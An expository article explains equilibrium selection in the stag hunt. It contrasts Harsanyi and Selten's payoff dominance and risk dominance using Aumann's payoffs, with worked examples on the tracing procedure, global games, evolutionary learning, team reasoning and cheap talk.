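# Payoff dominance and risk dominance in the stag hunt: Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection

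## The stag hunt and the two criteria

The stag hunt is a game in which two players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is a good choice for each only if the other is likely to do so too. The name comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A party of hunters lies in wait for a stag, which they can catch only if everyone stays at their post. If a hare runs past, any hunter who leaves to catch it will eat, but the others will lose the stag.

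Game theorists study the story because hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both stable outcomes, and standard theory gives the players no reason to expect one rather than the other. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten tried to solve this problem with rational criteria for selecting a single solution to every noncooperative game (one whose players cannot make binding agreements). Two of their criteria, which conflict in many stag hunts, are payoff dominance, which favours the outcome with the higher payoff for every player, and risk dominance, which favours the outcome that is less risky to aim for when players are unsure what the others will do.

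### Aumann's version of the game

A much-discussed set of payoffs comes from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), where he used them to argue that talk before play cannot secure the stag outcome. Two hunters choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. In the table below, the row is a hunter's own choice, and the first number in each cell is that hunter's payoff.

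| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both hunters go after the stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt hare, each gets 7. If only one goes after the stag, he gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 8, one point more than if both had hunted hare. In the simpler version that the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes in *The Stag Hunt* (2004), a hare hunter's payoff does not depend on the other's choice. The extra point makes little difference to the two criteria, but Aumann's argument about talk depends on it.

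The payoffs are utilities, so a hunter who is unsure what the other will do picks the action with the higher expected payoff.

### Two strict equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is strict if every player would lose by doing so. The stag hunt has two strict equilibria. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 8 instead of 9. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but in the stag hunt, as Skyrms points out, the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do.

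The game has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 7/8 and hare with probability 1/8. Against an opponent who does this, both actions have an expected payoff of 7.875. The equilibrium is therefore not strict, since a hunter would do equally well with any other strategy.

Game theorists have developed stricter definitions of Nash equilibrium, called refinements, to exclude implausible equilibria. Some refinements eliminate equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. Others eliminate equilibria that collapse once players make occasional mistakes. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) separates the question of which agreements players would have reason to keep from the question of which agreement they are likely to reach. Refinements address only the first question.

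Both equilibria of the stag hunt survive small mistakes. Suppose that each hunter goes for the wrong animal by mistake one time in twenty. If both mean to hunt stag, stag is still the better reply, worth 8.55 against 7.95 for hare. If both mean to hunt hare, hare is still the better reply, worth 7.05 against 0.45 for stag. These equilibria are strict, and small mistakes cannot upset a strict equilibrium because each player would lose by leaving it. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, notes that a strict equilibrium passes every test of this kind that game theorists had proposed. Choosing between two strict equilibria therefore requires a criterion that compares them.

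### Payoff dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it pays every player more. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, write that in such games Harsanyi and Selten have rational players select the equilibrium that pays everyone more than any other equilibrium does. In Aumann's game that is the stag equilibrium, which pays each player 9, compared with 7 in the hare equilibrium and 7.875 in the mixed equilibrium.

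Payoff dominance compares only the payoffs at the equilibria. The 0 for hunting stag alone and the 8 for hunting hare while the other player hunts stag do not affect it. Changing the 0 to minus a million would leave the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant. Payoff dominance also gives no ranking when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. The usual example is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. If the payoffs are 2 and 1 at one venue, 1 and 2 at the other, and 0 each if they fail to meet, neither equilibrium gives both players more.

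### Risk dominance and the Nash product

Risk dominance starts from a situation in which both players know that one of two equilibria is the solution, but neither knows which. Roughly, one equilibrium risk-dominates the other if players who reason from that uncertainty conclude that the other is too risky.

For games with two players and two actions each, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance using the players' deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what that player would lose by switching actions while the other player does not. The equilibrium's Nash product is the product of the two players' deviation losses, and the equilibrium with the larger Nash product risk-dominates the other. If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk-dominates.

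In Aumann's game, a hunter who deviates alone from the stag equilibrium loses 1, as his payoff falls from 9 to 8, while one who deviates alone from the hare equilibrium loses 7, as his payoff falls from 7 to 0. The Nash products of these deviation losses are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 7 × 7 = 49 for hare, so hare risk-dominates stag even though it gives both players a lower payoff.

Multiplying the losses, rather than adding them, keeps the comparison from depending on how each player's utility is scaled. Utility has no natural unit, so one player's numbers could all be ten times larger without any change in that player's preferences. This would multiply both Nash products by ten and leave their order unchanged, but it could reverse the order of the sums.

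For games with more players or more actions, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through the tracing procedure, a method for moving players from first guesses about each other's play to an equilibrium. The two definitions agree in two-by-two games.

### What the product measures

The Nash product can be understood by asking how confident a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag before doing the same. Suppose a hunter believes that the other will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag is then worth 9p on average, and hunting hare is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Stag is the better choice only if 9p exceeds 7 + p, so p must exceed 7/8.

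That figure is the threshold belief. A hunter who is 80 percent sure that the other will hunt stag still does better on average by hunting hare. In general, the threshold equals the deviation loss at hare divided by the sum of the two deviation losses, here 7/(1 + 7). It rises with the loss from hunting stag alone and falls with the loss from abandoning a joint hunt.

In a symmetric game, where both players face the same payoffs, risk dominance depends on whether the threshold is above or below one half. An equivalent test is which action a player would choose if they thought the other player was equally likely to choose either one. In Aumann's game, stag would then have an expected payoff of 4.5, the average of 9 and 0, and hare would have 7.5, the average of 8 and 7.

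The fifty-fifty test can fail to give an answer when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose that Ann would lose 3 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 1 by leaving the hare equilibrium, while Bob would lose 1 by leaving stag and 2 by leaving hare. Ann's threshold is 1/4 and Bob's is 2/3, so at even odds Ann prefers stag and Bob prefers hare. As van Damme explains, stag risk-dominates if the sum of the thresholds is below one, and hare does if it is above one. Here the sum is 11/12, so stag risk-dominates. The Nash products, 3 for stag and 2 for hare, give the same answer.

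They always do. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two players' deviation losses at stag, and h₁ and h₂ for their losses at hare. The thresholds sum to less than one when

h₁/(s₁ + h₁) + h₂/(s₂ + h₂) < 1.

Moving the second fraction to the right-hand side turns that side into s₂/(s₂ + h₂). Multiplying out the denominators and cancelling h₁s₂ from both sides leaves h₁h₂ < s₁s₂, which is the comparison of Nash products.

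The same comparison can be drawn as a square, with the probability that one hunter goes for stag along the bottom and the probability that the other does up the side. Each point is a pair of beliefs that the hunters might hold about each other. In Aumann's game, stag is the best choice for both hunters only in the corner where both probabilities exceed 7/8, which takes up 1/64 of the square. Hare is best for both where both probabilities are below 7/8, which takes up 49/64. In the remaining 14/64, one hunter should go for stag and the other for hare. The stag and hare areas are in the ratio 1 to 49, the same as the Nash products. Hare is less risky in the sense that it is the best choice under a far larger range of beliefs.

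The calculation shows how confident each hunter must be in the other for hunting stag to be the right choice. It doesn't show that real players hold beliefs spread evenly over the square. Hunters who both had good reason to be 95 percent confident in each other would be right to hunt stag, and the calculation gives them no reason to be less confident.

### The four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the Nash product from four axioms, conditions that they thought any sensible comparison of risk should meet. They apply to two-player games with two actions each and two strict equilibria. In van Damme's statement they come to this:

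- Completeness: in every such game, either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or neither does, and only one of these verdicts holds.
- Symmetry: if the players' positions mirror each other, except that they prefer opposite equilibria, neither equilibrium risk-dominates. The battle of the sexes is such a game.
- Best-reply invariance: if two games give each player the same best action against every belief about the other, they have the same risk-dominant equilibrium.
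- Payoff monotonicity: if an equilibrium risk-dominates or ties, and one player's payoff at it then rises while all other payoffs stay fixed, it risk-dominates.

Aumann's game shows how these axioms lead to the formula. When a player has two actions, their best replies depend only on their threshold belief, so best-reply invariance implies that the risk-dominance comparison can depend only on the two players' thresholds. In this game, both thresholds are 7/8.

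If one hunter's payoff from the joint stag hunt rises from 9 to 57 and nothing else changes, that hunter's deviation loss at stag rises from 1 to 49, and the threshold falls from 7/8 to 7/56, or 1/8. The other hunter's threshold stays at 7/8. A battle of the sexes has the same two thresholds if one player gets 7 at the first equilibrium and 1 at the second, the other gets 1 and 7, and both get 0 if they fail to coordinate. That game is symmetric, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other, and by best-reply invariance the same is true of the altered stag hunt.

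If stag had risk-dominated or tied in the original game, payoff monotonicity would have made it strictly risk-dominant after the increase, but it only tied. By completeness, hare must therefore risk-dominate in the original game. The same argument works for any pair of thresholds. If they sum to one, stag and hare tie; if the sum is above one, hare risk-dominates, and if it is below one, stag does. Selten (1995), in *An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games*, later characterised a measure of risk dominance for a wider class of games, using 11 axioms.

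This derivation depends mostly on best-reply invariance, which is also the easiest axiom to dispute. Suppose 8 is subtracted from a hunter's payoff in Aumann's game whenever the other hunts stag. Two stag hunters now get 1 each, two hare hunters still get 7 each, and a mismatch pays both players 0. The subtraction lowers the payoffs to stag and hare equally, so it changes no best reply. The thresholds are still 7/8 and hare still risk-dominates, but both players are now better off in the hare equilibrium than in the stag equilibrium. Because best-reply invariance requires the same selection in both games, it rules out any role for mutual gain. Harsanyi and Selten accepted the axiom for risk dominance but not for their theory as a whole, which, as van Damme observes, violates it by also comparing the payoffs of equilibria.

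### Worst cases and aversion to risk in money

Risk dominance takes account of how good an action's other outcomes are, as well as its worst one. The word "risk" can therefore mislead readers into thinking that the risk-dominant action is simply the one with the best worst case. In Aumann's game hare has both properties, since its worst payoff is 7 and the worst for stag is 0, but in other games the two properties can belong to different actions.

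*Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives a game in which the action with the better worst case is not the risk-dominant one. If both players hunt stag, each gets 16, and if both hunt hare, each gets 8. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 7. Hare has the better worst case, 7 against 0. But against an opponent who is equally likely to do either, stag has an expected payoff of 8 and hare 7.5. The Nash products are 81 for stag and 64 for hare, so stag risk-dominates hare.

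Those figures assume that the players are risk-neutral and care only about the average amount they win, so it is also a misreading to think that risk dominance reflects a dislike of gambling with money. Pease and Whitmeyer then treat the payoffs as sums of money and make the players risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the amount. At even odds, stag is now worth 2, the average of 4 and 0, while hare is worth about 2.74, so hare becomes risk-dominant although the sums of money are the same.

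Attitudes to money therefore matter, but one accounts for them when converting money into utility, before comparing the equilibria. Risk dominance then accounts for strategic uncertainty, the uncertainty about what the other player will do. Even players who are indifferent to monetary risk face it. In Aumann's game, with the payoffs read as money, each such player would need to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will play the payoff-dominant equilibrium strategy before playing it too.

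Pease and Whitmeyer also show when greater risk aversion can change which action is risk dominant. If both possible payoffs from one action lie between the two possible payoffs from the other, greater risk aversion can only widen the range of beliefs under which a player prefers the action with the narrower spread. In Aumann's game, hare yields 7 or 8 and stag yields 0 or 9. More risk-averse hunters would need even more confidence in each other before they chose stag, so hare would remain risk dominant.

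### When the criteria agree

The two criteria need not conflict in a stag hunt. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, gives a version of Aumann's game in which a lone stag hunter gets 6.9 instead of 0, with every other payoff unchanged. Both equilibria are still strict, and the stag equilibrium still gives both players more. But a player who deviates alone from the hare equilibrium now loses only 0.1, so the Nash product is 0.01 for hare and still 1 for stag. The threshold falls from 7/8 to 1/11, so a hunter who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the other will choose stag should choose it too. The stag equilibrium is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, even though hare has a slightly better worst case.

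With the other payoffs at Aumann's values, hare risk-dominates when a lone stag hunter gets less than 6, so the two criteria conflict. At 6, the deviation loss is 1 at each equilibrium and neither risk-dominates. Between 6 and 7, stag risk-dominates and the criteria agree. If a lone stag hunter still gets 0, stag also becomes risk-dominant once a joint hunt pays each player more than 15.

The conflict also varies in severity. In van Damme's own example, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hare risk-dominates there too, but by 4 to 1 rather than 49 to 1, and a hunter needs to be only two-thirds sure that the other will hunt stag for stag to be worth the risk.

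## How the general theory computes risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that every player could know and still have reason to follow. Van Damme traces their method to three requirements. The theory must recommend exactly one combination of strategies in every game. The recommendation must be self-enforcing, so that a player who expects the others to follow it cannot gain by doing something else. The recommendation must also depend only on the game's mathematical structure.

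Because the theory's recommendation depends only on the game's structure, it is the same for two villages whose hunters face the same payoffs, even if one village has hunted stag together for generations and the other has never managed it. The theory also requires a symmetric game to have a symmetric solution, which leaves only the mixed equilibrium in the battle of the sexes. With payoffs of 2 and 1, each player goes to their own favourite venue with probability 2/3, and they miss each other more often than not. Each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than the worse-off player would get if they met at either venue.

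### From the game to the candidates

Harsanyi and Selten first add small mistakes to the game, so that each player takes every available action with at least a tiny probability. They solve this altered game and then let the mistakes shrink to zero. To solve it, they split the game into any parts that can be solved separately, merge duplicate actions, and delete an action if another is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to others as well. Next they find the smallest sets of actions that contain every best reply to beliefs confined to the set, each of which supplies a candidate equilibrium. They compare the candidates in pairs, using risk dominance only where payoff dominance gives no ranking, and keep the least dominated until one remains. If they cannot narrow the candidates to one, they apply the tracing procedure to an even mixture of those left to find a new candidate.

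Aumann's game needs none of the early steps, because both of its strict equilibria are candidates from the start and the mixed equilibrium never becomes one.

### First guesses

Harsanyi and Selten compare the stag and hare equilibria for risk dominance by supposing that each hunter is unsure which equilibrium is the solution but assumes that the other hunter already knows.

Player 1 gives the stag solution some probability z, so he expects player 2 to hunt stag with probability z. He hunts stag if z is above his threshold belief of 7/8 and hare if it is below. Player 2 can reproduce this reasoning but does not know his z, so Harsanyi and Selten have her treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. One eighth of that range lies above 7/8, so she first guesses that player 1 will hunt stag with probability 1/8. Player 1 reaches the same first guess about her.

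Each hunter now chooses the best reply to the first guess about the other. Against an opponent who hunts stag with probability 1/8, stag has an expected payoff of 1.125 and hare 7.125, so both choose hare. Hare is also the best reply to hare, so their plans already form an equilibrium and need no adjustment. Hare therefore risk-dominates stag, in agreement with the Nash products.

The agreement holds in every two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, because the first guess about a player is always one minus that player's threshold. Ann's threshold is 1/4, so Bob's first guess is that she hunts stag with probability 3/4. That is above his own threshold of 2/3, so he hunts stag. Ann's first guess is that Bob hunts stag with probability 1/3, which is above her threshold of 1/4, so she hunts stag too. In general, each player prefers stag if one minus the other's threshold exceeds their own.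 For both players, this means the two thresholds sum to less than one.

### The tracing procedure

In larger games, the best replies to the first guesses may not fit together. The tracing procedure adjusts them gradually. At each stage, a player values an action at

(1 − t) × its payoff against the first guess + t × its payoff against the other player's current plan.

The weight t rises from 0, where only the first guess counts, to 1, which gives the original game. The procedure follows the equilibrium through the intermediate games to an equilibrium of the original one. Van Damme interprets t as the players' confidence in the current plans.

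Aumann's game can illustrate the adjustment if the first guesses about the two players differ. Suppose the first guesses are that player 1 will hunt stag with probability 1/2 and that player 2 will certainly hunt stag. Player 1 starts by planning to hunt stag, which is worth 9 to him against 8 for hare. Player 2 starts by planning to hunt hare, which is worth 7.5 to her against 4.5 for stag. Each would want to change plans after learning the other's plan.

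As t rises, player 1 gives more weight to player 2's plan to hunt hare. Stag is worth 9(1 − t) to him and hare 8(1 − t) + 7t, so he switches to hare at t = 1/8. Player 2 meanwhile gives more weight to player 1's plan to hunt stag. Hare is worth 7.5(1 − t) + 8t to her and stag 4.5(1 − t) + 9t. She would switch to stag at t = 3/4 if he still planned to hunt it, but he has already switched to hare by then. From t = 1/8 onwards both plan to hunt hare, and neither has a reason to change.

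Player 1 switches first partly because hunting stag alone would lower his payoff by 7, while missing a joint hunt would lower player 2's by only 1. Even if the first guess is that player 2 will certainly hunt stag, the procedure ends at stag only if the first guess gives player 1 a probability above 6/7 of hunting stag. At exactly 6/7, both players would want to switch at the same moment, and the path divides. The logarithmic version of the procedure handles such cases by adding a small penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero. In the corresponding case of van Damme's stag hunt, it leads to the mixed equilibrium. The two versions agree whenever the simpler, linear version gives a single answer.

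Harsanyi, who published the tracing procedure in 1975, noted that its result depends heavily on the first guesses. The procedure makes the players' expectations consistent but gives no independent reason to start from one set of guesses rather than another.

### Cycles

In games with more than two actions, risk dominance can also be cyclic. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, gives a two-player game with three equilibria, in which each player's payoffs are about 3, 2 and 1. The equilibrium with payoff 1 risk-dominates the one with payoff 2, which risk-dominates the one with payoff 3, which in turn risk-dominates the one with payoff 1.

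Payoff dominance would select the equilibrium worth 3 in this game, but a theory that used only risk dominance would need a way to break the cycle. Harsanyi and Selten's rule has each player reply to an even mixture of the three equilibria. Here the best reply is the strategy played in the equilibrium worth 2, although the equilibrium worth 1 risk-dominates it by a very wide margin. Van Damme points out that the rule takes no account of margins. Werner Güth and Bernd Kalkofen proposed a measure that does, based on how likely the other players must be to switch to a rival equilibrium before a player would want to switch too. Their measure never produces cycles, and in this game it selects the equilibrium worth 3.

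### Global games

Cycles do not arise in two-by-two games, but the calculation for these games still assumes that z is equally likely to take any value. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that this gives the selection rule a "somewhat ad hoc character", because Harsanyi and Selten assume the players' uncertainty instead of deriving it from something more basic.

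Van Damme and Carlsson's alternative starts from uncertainty about the payoffs. In a global game, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), they proved that in two-by-two games, as the errors shrink to zero, players who repeatedly rule out dominated strategies must play the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Van Damme works through an example in which a joint stag hunt pays each hunter 4 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets x + 1 if the other hunts stag and x if the other hunts hare, where x could reflect how many hares are in the forest. The game is a stag hunt if x is between 0 and 3. Whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag is better if x is below 0, and hunting hare is better if x is above 3. The hunters initially think every x from −1 to 4 is equally likely. Each then sees x with a small error, independent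 of the other's.

If the other hunts stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p and hare x + p, so stag is better only if x is below 3p. The rest of the argument works inward from the extreme cases:

- A hunter who observes a value above 3 hunts hare, whatever he thinks the other will do.
- A hunter who observes a value just below 3 thinks the other is about as likely to have seen a higher value as a lower one. So there is nearly an even chance, at least, that the other saw more than 3 and will hunt hare. This keeps p to about one half at most, and stag would then need an x below about 3/2. He therefore hunts hare too.
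- Once both hunters can work this out, the same reasoning applies to slightly lower observations, and then to lower ones still, until it reaches 3/2.
- A matching argument starts from observations below 0, where stag is always better, and extends the range for stag upwards to 3/2.

Each hunter should therefore hunt stag after observing less than 3/2 and hare after observing more. Risk dominance also switches from stag to hare at 3/2, because the deviation losses are 3 − x at stag and x at hare. If the payoff from a joint stag hunt is 9 instead of 4, and the range of possible x is wide enough, the switching point is 4. Aumann's game has this payoff of 9 and an x of 7, so his hunters should hunt hare.

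The errors can be tiny. Two hunters might both know that x is very close to 2, well within the range where hunting stag together gives a higher payoff. But each must allow for what the other may have seen, what the other may think he has seen, and so on, and a long enough chain of these possibilities includes a hunter who sees more than 3. In two-by-two games, the result doesn't depend on the exact distribution of the errors. But the players must be uncertain enough at the start to consider possible some games in which stag is always better and some in which hare is.

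The derivation replaces the uniform guess with assumptions that are also open to dispute. The hunters must follow a chain of reasoning that grows longer as the errors get smaller, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his hunters with far less rationality, since they hardly thought about the next day. The result also depends on the type of uncertainty. In Rousseau's story, a hare may run past one hunter and not another. If each hunter independently has a small enough chance of meeting a tempting hare, one equilibrium still has everyone hunting stag unless a hare appears. Another has everyone always hunting hare, so this kind of uncertainty does not select between them. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the choice between the two models depends on the situation.

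Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, extended the reasoning about missing common knowledge to games with many actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player should play their part whenever they think the others will play theirs with probability at least p. In Aumann's game, hare is p-dominant for any p of at least 1/8, and stag for any p of at least 7/8. They showed that players must end up at an equilibrium if it is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, a number that depends on how information is spread among the players.

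### More than two hunters

The global game and Harsanyi and Selten's first guesses lead to the same choice with two players, but can lead to different choices with more. Suppose n hunters can catch the stag only if all of them join. Each hunter gets 1 if the hunt succeeds, those who join a failed hunt get 0, and a hunter who chooses hare gets x, between 0 and 1, whatever the others do.

In Harsanyi and Selten's calculation, each hunter thinks that the others will either all hunt stag, with probability z, or all hunt hare. He joins if z is above x, so the first guess about him is stag with probability 1 − x. The hunters then treat their guesses about different people as independent. A hunter who joins therefore expects all n − 1 others to do so with probability (1 − x)^(n−1), and stag risk-dominates if

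(1 − x)^(n−1) > x.

Because the hunters are all in the same position, they all make the same choice and tracing has nothing to adjust.

In the global game, the observation of a hunter at the switching point is equally likely to have any rank among the n observations, so the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The chance that they all join is 1/n, so he should hunt stag if x < 1/n. If smaller parties sometimes succeed, he should compare x with the payoff from joining, averaged over party sizes from 1 to n.

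The table gives the value of x below which each rule selects stag. It includes two other rules that van Damme and Carlsson compare. Güth and Kalkofen's measure selects stag here if a hunter would join when each of the others tossed a coin to decide. A separate proposal by Güth amounts to treating all the others as a single player.

| Rule | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
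| Harsanyi and Selten | 0.500 | 0.382 | 0.176 |
| Global game | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.002 |

If three hunters can each get 0.35 from hare, Harsanyi and Selten's comparison favours stag and the global game favours hare. Van Damme and Carlsson attribute such differences to what each approach assumes about how correlated the other players' beliefs and actions are. With two hunters, each has only one other person to predict, so neither approach needs an assumption about correlation between other players. The fact that the two approaches agree in two-player games is therefore weak evidence for the uniform guess in larger groups.

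### Populations that learn

Risk dominance also appears in models where nobody reasons about anyone else's reasoning. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which the more successful action spreads, apart from occasional random changes called mutations. They found that in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the population settles on the risk-dominant one in the long run as mutations become rare. H. Peyton Young published related results the same year in *The Evolution of Conventions*.

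The reason is the threshold belief, which is 7/8 in Aumann's game. Suppose that 100 hunters play the game in random pairs and each usually picks the best reply to the population as a whole. If all of them hunt stag, 13 simultaneous mutations are enough to bring the share of stag hunters below 7/8, and the others then switch to hare because it is the best reply. If all of them hunt hare, 88 simultaneous mutations are needed to make stag the best reply. When mutations are rare, 88 at once are so much less likely than 13 that the population spends almost all of its time hunting hare.

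However, the long run may be very long. If every hunter revises each period and makes a mistake one time in a hundred, 13 or more mistakes occur in the same period about three times in a hundred billion periods. For practical purposes, a population that began by hunting stag would keep hunting stag.

The result also depends on how people learn. In *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) had players meet at random and move towards the action that had actually earned more on average. In symmetric two-by-two coordination games, the population then settles on the equilibrium with the higher payoff, even if the other is risk-dominant. With Aumann's payoffs, if two hunters in an all-hare population switch to stag and happen to meet, each earns 9 while everyone else earns 7, and the others copy them. Two mutations and a lucky meeting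 are enough, however large the population is. Upsetting an all-stag population of 100 in the same way takes at least 11 mutations.

Attitudes to risk can also change the outcome. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, modelled learners who don't simply average the possible payoffs. A parameter β sets how much extra weight they give to good outcomes (if β is positive) or bad outcomes (if it is negative). When one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, learners in large enough populations settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium if β is above a single cut-off and on the safer one if it is below. The pattern is the same if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, although the cut-off may be different.

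For Aumann's payoffs, when all mistakes are equally likely, Mohammadi and colleagues' formula gives a cut-off of about 0.47 for β. A learner with that β values stag, an even chance of 9 or 0, at about 7.56, while a risk-neutral learner would value it at 4.5. The learner at the cut-off also values hare, an even chance of 8 or 7, at about 7.56, so stag and hare tie in the fifty-fifty test. Risk-seeking learners can end up hunting stag because stag is risk-dominant once the payoffs reflect their attitude to risk.

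## Which criterion comes first, and whether talk can secure the stag outcome

When payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gives priority to payoff dominance. In Aumann's game it selects the stag equilibrium, although each hunter would need to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will hunt stag before doing so himself. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten chose this ranking despite knowing that its justification was questionable.

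### The case for payoff dominance

Harsanyi and Selten thought that risk dominance matters only when players are uncertain about what the others will do. They reasoned that if a single equilibrium is best for everyone, it is obvious which one to play, so the uncertainty disappears.

A related argument draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the hunters could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt stag. Both know they would agree on this, so each can hunt stag without a conversation.

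Van Damme and Carlsson reply that such arguments come close to assuming collective rationality. A hunter deciding alone needs a reason to expect the other to hunt stag. It is not enough that stag would be better for both, because the other hunter will act on that only if he expects the first to do so. They also doubt that the better equilibrium is always the more appealing one. Suppose you can win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but you lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90 percent sure that the stranger will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson think that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

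The difficulty does not depend on risk. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) discusses a simpler game, Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose high or low. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and almost everyone chooses it. Yet each player should choose high only if the other has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing it, and the other's choice depends on the same condition.

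A player with no information might treat the other's two choices as equally likely, and so choose high. Gold and Colman object that the other player can foresee this and will then certainly choose high, which contradicts the even odds. The same objection applies to the fifty-fifty test for risk dominance if one reads it as describing players' final beliefs. In Aumann's game, two hunters who started from even odds would both choose hare, and each could foresee that the other would. Harsanyi and Selten avoid the contradiction by treating first guesses as a starting point, which the tracing procedure then adjusts.

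### Reasoning as a team

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning to explain how individuals could be collectively rational. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their part in it. If both hunters reason this way, and both know that they do, they hunt stag.

Team reasoning differs from caring about the other person's payoff. If each hunter gave the other's payoff the same weight as his own, a joint stag hunt would be worth 9 to each, a joint hare hunt 7 and a mismatch 4, so hunting hare together would still be an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ken Binmore objects to team reasoning on the grounds that if players value their team's success, their payoffs should already reflect it. Including that value in the payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into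 a stag hunt, but the players must still choose between two equilibria.

Gold and Colman argue that choosing stag is rational for people who identify with the group. They doubt that rationality alone can require anyone to identify with the group, and think moral reasons are a more promising basis for such a requirement.

It may also be unclear which group should reason together. In Van Damme's three-player example, the third player can end the game at once, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two play. Those two can coordinate on an outcome that gives all three players 2, or on one that gives the two of them 3 each and the third player nothing. If they fail to coordinate, everyone gets nothing.

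This game has two equilibrium outcomes, one paying every player 1 and the other paying every player 2, so payoff dominance selects the second. But if all three players can act on their common interest, the first two can presumably act on theirs. They would take 3 each, and a third player who foresaw this would end the game at once. Van Damme therefore prefers to model any communication as part of the game instead of building its supposed results into the equilibrium selection rule.

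### Aumann's argument

Suppose that the two hunters can talk before they set out, but that nothing they say costs anything or binds them. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Each hunter says that he will hunt stag. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann argued that the conversation would make no difference:

1. Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag, whatever he intends to do himself. If he hunts stag, he gets 9 instead of 0. If he hunts hare, he gets 8 instead of 7.
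2. A hunter who intends to hunt hare therefore has a reason to say "stag", just like one who intends to hunt stag.
3. Because both would say it, the message tells the listener nothing about what the speaker will do.
4. An agreement to hunt stag therefore gives neither hunter a new reason to expect the other to keep it, so the agreement is not self-enforcing.

The third step concerns how much evidence the message provides. Suppose the listener at first thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the speaker intends to hunt stag. If speakers always say "stag", whatever they intend, hearing it leaves the figure at 60 percent. If half of those who intend to hunt hare would admit it, hearing "stag" raises the figure to 75 percent, which is still below the threshold of 7/8. The message would persuade this listener to hunt stag only if fewer than about 21 percent of the speakers who intend to hunt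 hare would lie.

Aumann accepted that hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium. A hunter who is certain that the other will keep the agreement loses 1 by breaking it. But Aumann argued that the agreement cannot create that certainty. Whether or not they talked, the hunters would hunt stag if they already trusted each other enough and hare if they did not.

A player who doubts that the others will keep an agreement to play a Nash equilibrium may do better by breaking it too. This challenges a common justification for Nash equilibrium, which is that players will carry out such an agreement because nobody gains by breaking it alone.

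### A game in which the argument fails

A hunter who intends to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag only because of a detail of Aumann's payoffs. He would no longer want this if a hunter's payoff fell by 1.5 whenever the other hunted stag, perhaps because a stag hunt disturbs the whole forest.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 7.5, 7.5 | 0, 6.5 |
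| **Hunt hare** | 6.5, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who deviates alone still loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 7 from the hare equilibrium. The threshold is still 7/8, and hare still risk-dominates. Stag still payoff-dominates, with a payoff of 7.5 compared with 7 for hare.

But a hunter who intends to hunt hare now wants the other to hunt hare too, since he gets 7 if the other does and 6.5 if the other hunts stag. He has no reason to say "stag" if the other might believe him. A hunter who intends to hunt stag wants the other to believe him, because he gets 7.5 if they both hunt stag and 0 if he hunts it alone. The message "stag" is therefore good evidence that the speaker intends to hunt stag, so the first step of Aumann's argument fails.

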